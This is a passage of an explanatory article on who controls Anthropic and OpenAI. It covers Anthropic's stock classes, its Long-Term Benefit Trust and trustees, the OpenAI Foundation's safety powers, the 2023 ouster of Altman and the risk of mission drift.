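At Anthropic's value on 3 December, 2% was about $32 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. One person with about 16,500 shares could meet it, as could about 1,650 people with ten shares each. That is far easier than at SpaceX, where a shareholder needs 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at its July valuation of $852 billion.

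A shareholder could sue Anthropic for ignoring the public when it released a model, or for ignoring shareholders when it held one back. The shareholder would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. Unless the charter says otherwise, failing to balance these interests isn't in itself bad faith or disloyalty, and most charters excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Directors would therefore rarely owe damages, though a court could still order the company to change course. Courts have had few occasions to apply the duty to balance these interests, so nobody knows how they would treat a case about a dangerous AI model.

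A company can also stop being a PBC. Gadinis notes that xAI was one in Nevada for about a year before it became an ordinary corporation. In Delaware, the board and the holders of a simple majority of the voting stock can make that change unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The protection PBC status offers therefore depends heavily on who chooses the directors and controls the votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

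Anthropic divides profits and votes among five classes of stock, according to the cover of its prospectus. Only the two classes with a claim on profits have resale value.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, employees and early investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly suppliers such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | The same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
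| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Class T and Class F have power over different decisions. The trust can fill four of the seven board seats without other shareholders' votes, while the founders can fill the other three and defeat any shareholder proposal.

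Class E could matter despite its narrow role. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use employees' votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, for example because three favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders would still have a lot of influence, because they together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. A founder can lose her place in the group by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

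The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three members for 90 days. Ya Libnan reports that founders' successors count as members, so the share could outlast all seven founders. After it disappears, the Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. But according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then be staggered, with roughly a third of its seats up for election each year. So shareholders will need up to three years to replace even the minority they elect. The trust will still choose the majority, and its share has no expiry date.

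### Who the trustees are

The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026, Lichtenberg listed four, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
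- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may suit a group whose main job is choosing directors, but the trustees will need technical advice to judge whether those directors are overlooking a danger.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The trustees own no shares, so they have one less reason to favour profit, but they could still defer to founders they admire or hesitate to start a fight that might wreck the company.

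### Three decisions at Anthropic

The four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, even if the other three directors objected. Amodei and his sister Daniela hold two of those three seats. If the four refused to act, the trustees could replace them.

Vacancies can weaken this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. The trust's three directors could then have tied with the other three in a vote to remove Amodei. The charter at the time let the chief executive break most ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, so the motion would have failed.

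Executives normally decide when to release a model. Popular AI reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't order the company to delay a profitable model. The trust's directors have enough votes on the board to order a delay. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that requires executives to bring such decisions to the board. A director on the board's safety and risk committee might have to ask them to.

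Shareholders couldn't reverse the delay, because the founders could defeat any proposal about it and a lawsuit would probably fail under the balancing duty. Anthropic's best-known acts of restraint seem to have come from its executives, not the trust. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and told investors that it had passed up image and video generation to save computing power for research and safety. These choices show that its leaders will sometimes give up revenue, but not whether the trust could force them to.

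Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that, before the IPO, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details of this override, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. The charter protected the trust's share, and loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October.

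According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust since the IPO. Amazon and Google have no votes and public shareholders have too few, so neither group can remove the trustees. But if the trust dismissed Amodei and most of the staff sided with him, the founders might be able to weaken or abolish the trust. The trustees therefore need the support of enough employees if they are to act against the founders.

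An earlier version of the charter also required that the trust be told of major events in advance. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust had to receive five days' notice before anyone transferred stock with at least half of the votes. Five days might be enough time to call a board meeting, but it is hardly enough to appoint new directors and stop a sale.

### What the founders' gifts change

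Each co-founder's Class A shares were worth about $29 billion on 3 December. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of them, which would leave each with about $5.8 billion at that price. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still help direct the Class F share.

The gifts reduce how much money the founders would lose by being cautious. A safety delay that cut Anthropic's value by $10 billion would cost each founder about $180 million now, but only about $36 million once she had given away 80% of her shares. She would also gain less from a reckless release. But her remaining $5.8 billion would still be far above the break-even holdings calculated earlier, so a founder who thought only of her own money and survival would probably still favour the riskier course. A founder might also want a high share price so that her gifts could do more good.

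Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund raises the same problem. It holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $102 billion on 3 December, which could pay for a great deal of medicine or safety research. The fund has no votes it could use to press for profit, but anyone hoping for a grant from it has a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic's Class N shares have a claim on profits but no votes, while OpenAI's Class N shares belong to the OpenAI Foundation and let it appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Microsoft and OpenAI's other shareholders have no override like the one at Anthropic.

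The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the 2025 restructuring. The foundation can receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI argues that its commercial success therefore gives the foundation more money for its mission. But if halting a model reduced OpenAI's July valuation by 10%, a 26% stake would lose about $22 billion. The foundation's first major commitment was $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks, so a well-meaning director might see a delay as taking money from patients.

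Anthropic's trustees don't face that conflict, because their trust has no claim on profits.

OpenAI began as a charity, so it couldn't restructure without satisfying the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Its undertakings to them include several rules that an ordinary PBC doesn't have:

- On safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
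- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own standards.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the commercial board.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

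On paper, OpenAI's rules are stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide a safety question, while Anthropic's may weigh danger against profit. But OpenAI's articles don't define what counts as a safety question, so its directors could treat a decision to release a model a month early as a commercial matter.

A new model goes first to an internal advisory group, which assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can then intervene, but this power is useful only if the committee learns of a danger in time and is confident enough to overrule the chief executive. The outside assessors described earlier could help, because some of their unredacted findings will go to the committee.

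The commercial board could dismiss Altman, or the foundation could appoint new directors who would. But the two boards consist largely of the same people. Stokel-Walker identifies two foundation directors who aren't voting members of the commercial board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the commercial board's meetings. Most of the foundation's directors would therefore be reviewing their own decisions. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that people who sit on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

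Shareholders can't take away the foundation's powers. But OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to relax the undertakings, and the law professor Jesse Fried thinks it might if the undertakings made an IPO difficult (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its greatest power, removing the chief executive, once, and the attempt failed within days. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned in protest.

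By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to accept Microsoft's offer of jobs. One of them was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it. On Tuesday night, the board agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The directors could lawfully have refused to give in, since nobody had outvoted them or beaten them in court. But they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the same people continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no mission-driven board. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This makes sense if the company's collapse would end the work, but Microsoft's offer meant that the work would probably continue.

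People still disagree about why the board acted:

- A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust and not concerns about safety. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, also said that the dismissal hadn't been about a specific disagreement on safety.
- Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.
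- Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of turning executives against one another.
- Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, believe that the directors acted at least partly because they thought the safety mission required it.

These accounts can be reconciled. Directors who oversee a dangerous technology depend on the chief executive to tell them about its dangers. If they stop believing him, they have a safety problem even if they don't object to any particular model. The directors' mistake may have been to give the public and the staff so little explanation. They were asking employees to risk their jobs and a lucrative share sale over evidence the employees hadn't seen.

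### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can hurt both investors and the mission by doing too much. Most critics worry instead that guardians will be too weak. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit could overrule investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, over objections to sales in the occupied territories. Several American states sold Unilever's securities in response. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream throughout Israel and the territories.

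Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The announcement can't explain most of that fall, because investors also disliked Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer-health business, and its costs were rising. But the directors clearly failed to achieve their own goal.

OpenAI is a less certain example. Fried points out that Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared most about safety and several leading safety researchers have left. The researchers might have left anyway. If the board had kept quiet, it would still have had a chief executive it didn't trust, and OpenAI's later commitments to the states might have been weaker without the scandal.

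Foundations can successfully use their power over a company when doing so serves the business. In October 2025, the foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk forced out the chair and most of the independent directors because it wanted faster change. The employees didn't revolt, perhaps because the foundation was trying to restore the company's growth. Anthropic's trustees would find it much harder to replace leaders for being too eager to grow.

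Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's override makes its trust workable, because trustees who know they can be removed will avoid extreme decisions. He was describing the arrangement before the IPO, when investors held that power. The same reasoning applies now that founders and employees hold it, but the trustees will compromise with them instead of with investors. Trustees who never do anything the founders and employees strongly oppose can still influence directors' appointments and ask awkward questions, but they probably couldn't stop a release the founders and employees were determined to make.

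### Whether the mission fades

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a clean company's shares are worth $100 each, and a buyer who could raise their value to $120 by polluting offers $110. A shareholder with ten shares gains $100 if she accepts. She may dislike the pollution, but her ten shares won't decide whether the takeover succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. If enough shareholders reason this way, the buyer takes over and the company starts polluting. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore start polluting before a buyer appears.

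Refusing a takeover offer differs from the vote described earlier, in which small shareholders chose caution because it cost them so little. A shareholder who refuses the offer gives up the $10 a share herself, while one who votes for caution loses money only if her side wins.

Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's mission with unequal voting rights, charter rules or a board like a charity's. Anthropic and OpenAI use all of these. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these measures guard against ordinary shareholders, while the main threat to both companies' missions comes from "superstakeholders". These are groups, such as employees and computing suppliers, that own a large claim on future profits and that the company can't easily replace. In 2023, OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board, but its staff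 and Microsoft still pressured the board into reinstating Sam Altman as chief executive.

The argument fits the evidence from 2023 well. It also raises a serious concern about Anthropic's newer arrangements, because the founders and employees who could overrule the trust also have the strongest financial incentive to accept risk.

On the other hand, many of Anthropic's employees joined because they were worried about AI, and they may notice a danger before the trustees do. A staff override could protect the mission if the trustees became careless or wanted the company to grow faster. Drift from the mission can also have causes other than money. When Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development, it argued that less careful rivals would carry on, and even employees who owned no shares might have accepted that argument.

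Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He argued that developers need so much capital that even inventive structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Anthropic says its structure gives directors and founders room to resist that pressure. It warned in its prospectus that their decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests even in the long term, and investors still bought $81.3 billion of stock. This is fair evidence that a company can raise money without promising to put profit first. But investors may also have bought because they expected such conflicts to be rare, and Anthropic told them that safety and capability reinforce each other.

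### To whom the guardians answer

Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals". Anthropic's trustees act for humanity, which can't vote them out, whereas a fund manager's clients can leave. There is also no agreed measure of how well the trustees are doing their job. The formal checks on them are the votes they cast on one another each year and the override. The trust's designers wrote in 2023 that the company and some long-standing shareholders could also go to court to enforce the trust's terms. People who own no shares can't do this, although the trust exists for their benefit.

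OpenAI's foundation is more accountable to public officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue a charity's directors if they violate its charitable purpose. Private critics have had less success. Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued OpenAI over its shift toward profit, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have limited staff and many other duties, and OpenAI can give them far more paperwork than they can study. But voters can remove them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can remove its trustees. People elsewhere in the world have as much to lose from a disaster as those voters do, but they can't vote for either official.
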